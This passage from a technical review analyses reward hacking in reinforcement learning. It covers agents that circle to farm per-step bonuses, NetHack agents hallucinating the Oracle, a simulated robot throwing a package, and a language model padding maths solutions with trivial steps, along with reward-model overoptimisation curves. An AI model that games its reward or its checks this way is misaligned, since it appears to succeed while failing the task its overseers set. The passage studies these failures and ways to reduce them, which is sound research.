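Since γⁿ is always positive, circling is worth more than reaching the goal whenever b > (1 − γ)R. With γ = 0.99, which Wang and colleagues used, and R = 1, the break-even bonus is 0.01 per step. At a bonus of 0.02, circling is worth 2, compared with 1 for the goal.

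An agent that receives R one step later loses (1 − γ)R. If the reward for a step is larger than this loss, the agent should always take one more step before finishing. The distance to the goal affects the size of the difference in return between finishing and taking another step, but not its sign, so an agent next to the green square has the same preference as one on the far side of the grid.

The real task differs from this calculation in three ways. First, episodes end after a limited number of steps. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 for this grid, which lowers the value of circling for the whole episode only slightly, from 2 to 1.997. The best plan would be to circle until the last step and then enter the goal, which collects both rewards, but the agent can't time this because it sees only a 7×7 area of the grid and has no clock.

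Second, the reward for reaching the goal shrinks with time, from 0.975 for a direct route of 18 steps to 0.55 halfway through the episode. Each step of delay therefore costs (1 − γ)R plus another 0.0014 from the shrinking reward, which puts the break-even bonus at about 0.011 early in the episode and 0.007 halfway through. An agent that has already wasted time has less reason to stop. (A reward that depends on elapsed time is awkward for theory as well, since the time isn't part of what the agent sees. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaced it with a fixed reward for this reason.)

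Third, the function gave a bonus only for forward steps, and turning is a separate action in MiniGrid. In the tightest circle, around four squares, every second action is a turn, so the average bonus falls to 0.01 per step and circling has almost no advantage over reaching the goal. On a loop around the edge of an area three squares by six, 14 of every 18 actions are forward steps, so the average is 0.016, which clearly beats reaching the goal. If the function checked only which action the agent chose, and not whether it moved, the agent could do better still by pressing forward against a wall.

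The calculation identifies the most rewarding behaviour, which isn't always what an agent learns. Agents on this grid rarely find the goal, so this one may have started circling because the only reward it had received was for forward steps. But it did reach the goal in about one episode in twenty. With a bonus well below the break-even point, those successes would have pushed PPO's updates towards reaching the goal more often. At 0.02, staying away from the goal earned more, which would explain why the agent kept circling.

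This is good evidence of bonus exploitation, although it comes from one agent, and Wang and colleagues describe its behaviour in a single sentence without a map of its path. The high reward and the circling distinguish this agent from one that has learned nothing in particular. The success rate alone would not have been enough, because this agent succeeded in 5% of episodes and agents without any bonus succeeded in 2.3%.

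### Other ways the code fails

The second recurring problem Wang and colleagues found in the generated functions was that the language model misunderstood the game's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, and 0 means turn left, but the model sometimes treated the numbers as compass directions. It also wrote code that looked up information the game does not provide. A third problem, bonuses too small to help, was rarer and hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures. Wang and colleagues don't report how many functions had each problem.

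These problems would affect training differently. Flooding gives the agent a bonus it can exploit. A bonus for the wrong action might do the same if the agent can repeat the action without losing anything by it. Otherwise, it might only add noise. A bonus that is too small would have little effect.

Better documentation reduced the misunderstandings. When the team gave the model a complete description of the interface, every function it then used passed an automatic check for invalid actions and missing information. That check can't detect a function that uses a valid action number for the wrong purpose.

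In one published example of these repairs, the first reward function for a DoorKey agent gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step of holding the key. If the agent could collect the 0.01 forever, it would be worth 1, about as much as the goal. In a trial run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time.

The team sent the code and results back to the model with a warning. The model removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for moving further right than before in the episode, which the agent can't collect twice for the same column. Success in the trial rose to 67%, and then to 78% after the model increased several bonuses. The final version had one-off bonuses for the key and the door and a penalty for standing still too long. An agent trained on it for the full 3,000 episodes reached 99%.

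Removing the repeated bonus probably helped, but the model changed several things in each revision, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from that change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions also lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

### Large gains and some losses

The table gives average success rates in percent over the last hundred training episodes.

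| Environment | What the agent must do | No bonus | One request | Revised | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | Key, door, goal | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | The same on a larger grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | Search a corridor with a locked door | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | Key, door, box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | Find a hidden key behind an obstruction | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
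| BlockedUnlockPickup | Move a ball, then key, door, box | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | Cross six rooms | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LavaGap | Reach the goal without touching lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | Find the goal in one of four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Reward code from a single request to the language model raised average success on DoorKey-8×8 from 2.3% to 58.3%. The standard deviation across seeds was 47 points, close to the largest possible, so most functions must have worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the variation came from the function. Success varied by only 0.3 points when they trained ten agents on the same function, but by 47.5 points when they kept the training seed fixed and changed the function. When they tested every combination of five functions and five seeds, the choice of function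 accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance, with an uncertainty range from 66% to 100%.

The small DoorKey grid gives clearer evidence of harm because agents there solve the task without help. Reward functions written in a single request lowered average success from 99.8% to 85.3%, and the spread suggests that one or two of the ten functions caused nearly all of the loss by stopping agents from learning the task.

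In LavaGap, the agent has to get past a strip of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward (*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Reward functions written in one request cut the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. With revised functions it fell to 54.4%, a drop small enough to be chance given how much results varied between seeds. In FourRooms, where both the start and the goal are random (*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), every bonus did worse than no bonus.

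Neither task involves picking up a key or unlocking a door, events that naturally suit a one-off bonus. A function for these tasks probably has to reward movement or apparent progress instead, and such rewards are easier to get wrong. People have the same difficulty, since the hand-written function did even worse than the generated ones in FourRooms.

Wang and colleagues report success rates but not what the agents did when they failed, so it is unclear whether the agents in these two environments exploited their bonuses. In LavaGap, counting how the failed episodes ended would help, because an agent collecting a repeatable bonus would tend to survive until time runs out, whereas one that navigates poorly would more often die in the lava.

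The robot tasks showed little benefit. A single request raised a simple simulated arm's success rate at reaching a target from 65% to 77%. In two tasks that already reward the robot at every step for moving forward, no generated function reliably improved performance. For the one-legged hopper, longer training mattered more. Over the same total of 1,600 episodes, agents earned 882 with the standard reward but 525 with the original revision procedure.

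### How much of the gain came from diagnosing failures

Wang and colleagues present reward design as a form of debugging, in which the model receives evidence of a particular failure and corrects it. The main comparison can't establish this, because the model also received better instructions when revising functions. Every request for a revision included a fixed list of warnings, such as not to reward every step and not to mistake action numbers for directions, which the requests for single functions lacked.

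They therefore tried two weaker kinds of feedback. One gave the model only the numbers from the trial run and asked for a better function. The other added the fixed warnings but left out any diagnosis of the current function.

| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and fixed warnings | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, fixed warnings and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

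The fixed warnings recovered about two-thirds of the difference between the top and bottom rows on DoorKey and nearly four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The diagnosis may have helped further, but neither remaining gap was statistically significant. One seed accounts for 9.9 points of the 10-point gap on DoorKey, because it ended at 1% with the fixed warnings alone and at 100% with the diagnosis.

In a stricter experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model the same warnings and a complete description of the interface from the start. They then compared each revised function with the exact function it came from, using the same training seed for both. They repeated this with three language models.

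| Model | Task | Before revision | After revision | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

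None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple testing. This weakens the claim that revision helps in general, but it isn't strong evidence that revision has no effect, because ten seeds are few when results vary this much.

With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision improved four seeds and left six unchanged. The test measures how often differences this large would appear if the sign of each one were random. Four differences have only 16 combinations of signs, and two of those are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. Correcting for six tests raises it to 0.75, so the result could not have been statistically significant however large the four improvements were.

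The better instructions seem to have helped even without revision. Haiku's first attempts succeeded 79.2% of the time on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 58.3% in the main experiment, and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, compared with 31.2%. A developer can therefore prevent some reward flooding by telling the model beforehand not to reward every step.

KeyCorridor results also vary a lot when the same procedure is repeated. A second run of the revision method with five seeds reached 55.2% success, compared with 86.7% in the first. When the team removed the text descriptions of events from the interface, success rose to 86.8%, possibly because the model had been writing overly specific rules around those descriptions. This variation makes the headline KeyCorridor figure a poor guide to what another team should expect.

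Agents without a bonus reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 after 4,500 training episodes, the most that the revision method could use including its trial runs, so longer training does not explain the gains. However, choosing among several functions worked about as well as diagnosing one. Picking the best of three independent functions after short trials gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. A small Eureka-like search, with two candidates and two revisions, scored slightly higher on average than diagnosis did with the same model, number of requests and training budget, but the differences could be due to chance.

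### Exploits that survive selection

Selecting reward functions by success rate would have eliminated the one that made the agent walk in circles, even if nobody knew why its success rate was low. But it keeps any function whose agent passes the success check, even in a way the designers did not want.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which a simulated humanoid had to deliver a package. The instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target, but the success check tested only whether the package arrived. The robot trained with reward code from a Eureka-style search threw the package to the target.

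This is a mild form of task-reward exploitation. The package does arrive, whereas the NetHack agent only hallucinated the Oracle, but the success check did not require the gentle delivery that the designers wanted. The search received only numerical results, and these were good, so it had no basis for rejecting the function.

Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, adds a vision-language model to the search. GPT-5 divides the instruction into steps, watches videos of the trained robot, scores each step and describes what went wrong before it revises the code. In one early version, the robot leaned on the box with its torso and pushed it to the target that way. GPT-5 noticed that the hands were hardly touching the box and changed the reward to

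reward for moving the box = forward progress × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand loses contact, the minimum is zero and the robot earns nothing for moving the box. Multiplying the terms prevents the robot from making up for a missing term by earning more from another, as it could if they were added.

On this task, RDA reached full success early in the search, but it scored 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for the Eureka-style search. Over four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following the instruction and the Eureka-style search averaged 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. On twelve simpler robot-arm tasks, the Eureka-style search did nearly as well as RDA on both measures, so a high success rate was a more reliable sign of good behaviour there.

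GPT-4.1 produced the scores for following instructions and also judged videos. RDA selects functions that a vision-language model rates highly, and its results are then scored by another vision-language model, which gives it an advantage over the Eureka-style search. This advantage may account for some of the difference. The thrown package is more convincing evidence than the averages because it is visible in the published images.

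A real robot provides a more independent test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search guided by the simulated score will favour rewards without safety terms. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk forward and tested it on a five-metre track, where the policy from plain Eureka moved 0 metres.

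In their version, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to include reward terms for stability and smooth movement. They also varied friction, weight and other physical properties during training, which plain Eureka did not. The resulting policies covered 4.64 metres on average. Without that variation, robots trained on the safer reward still covered 4.17 metres, the same as with a reward and training conditions designed by people. Most of the improvement over plain Eureka therefore seems to come from the reward. It is less certain that the plain Eureka policy failed because it exploited the simulator, since Ma and colleagues measured how far the robot walked but not whether its policy relied on a flaw in the simulation.

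## Bonuses learned or prompted during training, with no reported exploit

Several teams have trained agents on a language model's judgements and reported only benefits. ONI labels game messages while the agent plays. In a DoorKey study, a language model rates every state the agent enters. A third method fits language-model features to the task's actual reward. None of the three teams reports watching successful agents for exploits, so the lack of reported exploits is evidence only against exploits that their measurements could have revealed.

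### Labelling messages while the agent plays

Motif, whose agent hallucinated the Oracle, learned its bonus before its agent began training. Zheng and colleagues object that the data for the bonus came from an agent that had trained for a billion steps on the game score. Collecting data this way requires a reward the agent can readily learn from, which a sparse task lacks. ONI instead takes its messages from its own agent's play.

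ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on a separate machine. New messages go into a queue, and Llama labels the most recent first. The agent doesn't wait for the labels, so it plays at 80% to 95% of its normal speed. In a run of 2 billion steps, which takes about 20 hours, Llama labels roughly 810,000 messages, or about 0.04% of what the agent sees.

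Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning labels into a bonus:

| Version | What Llama decides | Bonus for a message | Weight β, sparse tasks | Weight β, score task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Helpful or unhelpful | 1 if a stored label says helpful, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Classification | Helpful or unhelpful | 1 if a small network gives "helpful" a probability above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
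| Ranking | Which of two messages shows more progress | A network's standardised score if above average, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Retrieval looks up messages in a hash table and gives no bonus for one that Llama hasn't labelled. The classifier can recognise a new message that resembles labelled ones. Ranking works like Motif, except that it standardises scores with a running mean and standard deviation. Like Motif, all three versions divide the bonus by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode.

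Agents trained on the task reward alone failed completely on the three sparse tasks: reaching the Oracle, the staircase on the third level and the staircase on the fourth. All the ONI versions did much better. Classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks but did worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval did slightly worse than classification, and ranking brought no clear gain. These comparisons use five seeds, and Zheng and colleagues publish the success rates as curves without exact figures.

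As in Motif, the weights give the agent little reason to give up the task reward for the bonus. Zheng and colleagues also make finding the Oracle worth 500, while each different helpful message adds at most 0.48 per episode with classification. Without discounting, an agent would need more than 1,000 different helpful messages to match the Oracle. But it learns from the bonus alone until it first finds the Oracle.

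Dividing the bonus by the count seems to matter more than the language model on these tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested a simplified version of ELLM, which scores a message by adding up its word vectors and comparing the sum with that of a goal sentence. This version performed nearly as well as ONI and Motif when its bonus was divided by the count, but never succeeded on any of the test's three tasks without that division. The agents that failed may have repeated a few messages that earned high bonuses, as Motif's agent did when its designers removed the count, but the published results don't describe their behaviour.

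The language model mattered more for more complicated goals. One goal favoured collecting gold over fighting, and another favoured the reverse. The word-vector bonus produced nearly identical agents for both, because a sum of word vectors ignores how the words fit together. ONI's retrieval version produced one agent that collected more gold and another that killed more monsters.

### Progress without a task reward

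Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold, and the number of different locations visited. ONI's classification version beat Motif on three of the four measures.

This is a useful check for bonus exploitation, even though the team presents it as a way to see what the bonus prioritises. An agent that triggered highly rewarded messages without playing better would get a high bonus but make little progress. Three of the four measures are close to the prompt's instructions to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. They still come from the state of the game, so an agent can't raise its experience level just by producing messages that sound like progress. The number of locations is the measure most independent of the prompt, which doesn't mention exploration.

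The check can't detect task-reward exploitation, because these agents receive no task reward. It therefore leaves open whether ONI's agents reached the real Oracle.

### Oracle successes that nobody inspected

Zheng and colleagues knew that earlier agents had hacked the Oracle task, but they don't say in their results or their appendix of additional experiments whether ONI's successful agents were hallucinating. They also don't report results on the corrected version of the task, which rejects hallucinated Oracles.

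There are reasons to suspect that some of ONI's successes relied on the hallucination routine. ONI used the original success check, and its prompt, like Motif's, favours agents that kill monsters. The game settings also include a single command for eating, which the routine depends on. However, Motif's agent looked for the real Oracle after a small change in the prompt's wording, and the prompts for ONI's retrieval and classification versions differ much more from Motif's original prompt.

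ONI's lower success rate on the Oracle task is hard to interpret because Motif's known advantage there came from an exploit. A system that scores lower than Motif might be worse at the game, worse at exploiting the task, or less prone to exploit it. Recording the dungeon level at each success would be enough to tell, since the real Oracle is never on the first level.

Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on this task. With Llama 2, agents trained with the larger model had done much better, mostly through the exploit. The change could mean that both Llama 3.1 versions lead agents to the exploit, or that neither does.

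### Rating every state in DoorKey

Quadros and colleagues tested their prompting method on the 8×8 DoorKey grid. They raised the time limit from 640 to 896 steps and trained with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. The agent's reward was

total reward = task reward + β₁ × novelty bonus + β₂ × language-model rating

Llama 3.2 supplied the rating, a number from 0 to 10. The novelty bonus came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each state s into a probability distribution q(z|s) over a short code z. The bonus is

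KL( q(z|s) ‖ p(z) )

which measures how far that distribution lies from a standard one, p(z). In one dimension, if both distributions have a variance of 1 and their means are 2 apart, the bonus is 2²/2 = 2 before rescaling. The idea is that surprising states lie further away.

The team ran each set-up three times, for about 5,000 episodes:

| Run | Novelty bonus only | Novelty bonus and rating |
|---|---|---|
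| 1 | Mostly 0.6 to 0.7 | Below 0.2, often near 0 |
| 2 | Near 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Reported average | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination learns faster and more reliably. Three runs are too few to support this, especially since the best single run used no language model. Their descriptions of the runs also don't clearly support the averages, since taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 0.3 for both set-ups. They say in the abstract that the combination also beat the rating alone and plain A2C, but they show neither comparison in the results section.

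The paper reports no search for an exploit. The reward could allow one, because nothing lowers the rating when an agent stands still facing the door. At γ = 0.99, any bonus above 0.01 per step is worth more than reaching the goal. If the code uses ratings unscaled, a steady rating of 8 would exceed that threshold whenever its weight, β₂, is above about 0.00125. The paper doesn't give the weights. An agent could also collect the novelty bonus repeatedly, because a state can stay far from the standard distribution after the network has learned it well.

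The run that used the rating and nearly failed might be such a case. Quadros and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in a local optimum, which would be consistent with the agent settling in front of the door. But one of the runs without a rating failed as well, so the language model isn't necessarily the cause. It is also unclear whether the curves show the task reward alone or the total including the bonus. If they show the total, a low curve would suggest that the agent wasn't collecting much bonus, and the higher average for the combined method could come from the bonus.

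### Fitting the reward to what the task paid

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the bonus with the task reward as part of training, which neither ONI nor the DoorKey study does. It covers tasks that give a reward only once, at the end of each episode, and assumes that this reward, R, is a sum of rewards for individual steps that the agent never sees. It aims to recover those step rewards, a problem called return decomposition.

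First, GPT-4o writes a function φ that turns the state and action into a few meaningful numbers, such as the height of a robot's torso. A small network f then combines these numbers into one reward for the step. Training adjusts f to minimise

E[ ( R − Σₜ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)) )² ]

which is the average squared difference between what an episode paid and what f predicts for it. The agent trains on f's rewards instead of the payment at the end, and f keeps learning from the agent's new episodes.

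The fit discourages exploits like that of the circling agent Wang and colleagues found. Suppose f gave a reward of 0.02 for each forward step and an agent took 600 of them without reaching the goal. The predicted total would be 12 and the true total 0, so the squared error would be 144 and training would lower the reward for those steps. Each time the agent repeated the trick, it would add another training example with a true total of 0. If the predictions added up to the true total in every possible episode, each policy's expected undiscounted total would be the same under both rewards, so the best policy would stay the best.

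Fitting the network f also makes the language model's mistakes less harmful. *Latent Reward* (2024), a longer version with appendices, includes a function that GPT-4o wrote for a simulated humanoid that has to stand up. One feature measures how upright the torso is as 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of four numbers that describe its orientation. This gives 0 for a robot standing upright and −0.41 for one lying flat, but also 0 for one that is upside down. A reward program that just added this term would give the same reward for it in a headstand as in a proper stance. The network f can learn to rely more on torso height, another of the features.

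Qu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot tasks and six tasks with several agents. It outperformed other return-decomposition methods and did about as well as training on the true reward for each step, sometimes better. In the appendix, it also beat reward functions that a language model wrote directly, in the style of Eureka. The team scored agents in all these comparisons by the true return, so an agent that collected the fitted reward without doing the task would have scored badly. The results are good evidence that agents didn't exploit the fitted reward, although the team doesn't report checking whether they exploited flaws in the true reward.

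### What the fit cannot correct

The fit constrains only the total for each episode, so the rewards for individual steps can still be wrong. The appendix of *Latent Reward* compares them with the true ones on two robot tasks:

| Average error per step | Latent Reward | RD | RRD, unbiased version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Running robot | 0.7 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

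RD and RRD fit an episode's total reward in similar ways, but without features from a language model. On the running task, an error of 0.7 per step could add up to 700 over a 1,000-step episode if the errors all had the same sign. Fitting the total tends to make the errors cancel out, at least in episodes like those f was trained on. A new kind of behaviour may still receive too much reward until f is trained on it.

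The appendix illustrates another error with an imagined agent that must find a hidden button to open a door. A light switch is easier to reach, so many successful episodes also include turning on the light. A network given both as input may reward turning on the light, and the agent may get stuck switching it on. GPT-4o can prevent this by leaving the light out of φ, but it can also leave out something important, which f then cannot learn to use.

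The method also needs episode rewards to vary. If every episode's reward is 0, f fits perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, and the agent learns nothing. An agent in the 8×8 DoorKey grid would therefore first have to reach the goal by some other means. In their one fully sparse test, Qu and colleagues rewarded the running robot only if it finished more than 500 units from the start. Their method did better than the alternatives, though a single yes-or-no reward doesn't fit the assumption that R is a sum over steps.

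A bonus that tracks the task reward also reproduces the task reward's flaws. If Motif's agent had been trained this way, each hallucinated Oracle would have trained f to give larger bonuses for the steps that led to it.

### Frozen and online bonus models

Motif's reward model stays fixed while the agent trains, so any loophole in it remains for the whole run. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports that agents learned to exploit frozen reward models in early experiments, and recommends collecting feedback during training so that people can correct loopholes as agents find them.

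ONI does part of this. Suppose its classifier wrongly rewards a message that Llama hasn't labelled yet. When an agent starts producing that message, the message moves to the front of the labelling queue. Llama labels it unhelpful, and the classifier learns to stop rewarding it. Retrieval avoids the problem because an unlabelled message earns no reward.

But this corrects only the small network's mistakes. In the retrieval and classification versions of ONI, Llama labels each message only once, so a message wrongly labeled helpful keeps that label for the rest of training. Llama also labels each message in isolation, so its labels don't reflect whether an agent is repeating itself, which a person watching could notice. The count limits the damage from repetition, and it would also do so with a frozen model.

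In one test of the ranking version, Zheng and colleagues kept only one copy of each message before drawing pairs for Llama to compare, and the agent failed to learn. They suspect the cause was the blank message, which is the most common one in play but became just one of about 70,000 entries, so it appeared in only about one pair in 35,000. The network then had little evidence about how much to reward it. The failure looks more like a result of noise than of exploitation, though they don't report what the agent did.

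Online learning can make reward hacking worse if the labels come from the reward that the agent is hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests agents on deliberately flawed rewards. One comparison method learns a reward model from early experience and then freezes it, because a model that kept learning would learn to reward the exploit too. Freezing worked where the early data already captured the true reward, but elsewhere the agent hacked the reward. Latent Reward also learns from the task reward, so it is vulnerable when that reward is flawed. ONI's labels come from Llama instead of the success check, which avoids this problem, but ONI still adds the flawed task reward to the bonus.

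An agent may also influence what a reward model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child gets more reward by asking the mother. The paper calls this process riggable because the child's choice of parent changes which reward it can expect to learn. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled.

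ONI's retrieval version is close to uninfluenceable in this sense. The agent affects which messages Llama labels and when, but hardly affects the labels themselves. The ranking version is easier to influence because it standardises scores against recent experience. If a message scores 2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the bonus is 2 before counting. An agent that sees many high-scoring messages might raise the mean to 1.5, which cuts the bonus to 0.5 if the standard deviation stays the same. This discourages repetition, but a run of poor messages also raises the bonus for a mediocre one. An agent trained with PPO is unlikely to exploit this deliberately, because PPO improves the policy against the current bonus and doesn't account for how the agent's behaviour changes the next one. The agents in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, know how the learning process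 works and choose their behaviour accordingly.

A bonus learned alongside one agent can also work well for that agent but poorly for a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models alongside agents, then froze each model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. On a running task, giving the first agent more training between rounds of feedback improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse. The comparisons used as feedback were based on the true reward, so systematically bad labels weren't the cause. The researchers suspect that the better-trained agents supplied mostly examples of good running, which left the reward model with too little data on how untrained agents move.

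In a simpler task, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The first agents rarely visited the other room, and some reward models accidentally gave it very high rewards. New agents went there and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this task. The first agents did equally well with one model or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

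Motif passes a version of this test by design, because it trains every agent from scratch on a frozen bonus. Zheng and colleagues don't report training new agents from scratch on ONI's final reward models. If a new agent failed with one of those models, the bonus would have worked partly because it changed along with the first agent, and its flaws might have stayed hidden because the first agent never encountered them.

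Repeatedly retraining the reward model seems to reduce exploitation without ending it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies language models trained in rounds, each with a new reward model learned from preferences. The gap between the learned reward and the true one shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

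## Language models trained with grader and step rewards

In the cases so far, the agent was a small network that played a game or moved a robot, but it can also be a language model in training. On a maths problem, for example, the model may earn the task reward only for a correct final answer, while a second model adds a bonus by scoring each step of the working. This setup has produced very clear cases of bonus exploitation. In one experiment, a model learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps, and its accuracy fell to less than half its level before training.

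### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. The reward is usually zero until the last token, and may come from a fixed rule (such as comparison with a known answer), a reward model trained on comparisons between responses, or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

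Researchers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 for this kind of training because responses have a finite length. This makes padding more attractive than circling was in MiniGrid. The break-even bonus, (1 − γ) times the reward for finishing, falls to zero, so any positive bonus per step makes it worth writing one more step before the answer, up to the length limit. The model can still earn the task reward by answering after it pads.

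### A score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model trains on a grader's score with no separate task reward. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, replaced human judges. The team used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

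They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy π₀:

KL = E[ ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where y is a response drawn from the new policy π. Suppose the new policy gives only 1% of the responses that the old one would have given, in the same proportions. Each of those responses is now 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score followed

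R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and the starting policy scores 0. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at zero when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches 20.

The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The curve for this method was R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right when d is close to 0.

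Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. For a response whose proxy score is z above average, the expected gold score is then above average by

z × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but more optimisation still raises the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A policy can learn to trigger such errors, so this is closer to exploitation than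 to noise.

A common safeguard subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. The policy moved less from its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger policy made little difference to overoptimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

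*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold standard, and the 2022 formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

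The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K follows because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

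The ceiling rises very slowly with data. If pM grows from a thousand to a million, the part that depends on data rises from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Once K is larger than about ln(pM), moving the policy further can't raise the ceiling, so that is roughly where training should stop. Aouad and colleagues report that a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, which came from experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. In their idealised case, the gain stays within a constant factor of the ceiling however far the policy is allowed to move.

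### A critic that helped

A grader can also add a bonus to a task reward, as in the games. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 large to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A small classifier gave one reward for the sentiment of the finished text. The critic, GPT-3.5, picked out positive and negative phrases. Each token earned 1 in a positive phrase and −1 in a negative one, and these token rewards had a weight of 0.2.

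In their example, a sentence praises a film's visuals in two words and criticizes its story in three. The classifier gives it −2 at the end, and the bonuses add 0.2 × (2 − 3) = −0.2. The total only changes from −2 to −2.2, but the model now learns which words lowered the reward.

| Reward | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
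|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 54.1% | 93.6% | 13.98 | 0.78 |
| Task reward and critic's bonus | 59.1% | 95.6% | 13.79 | 0.80 |

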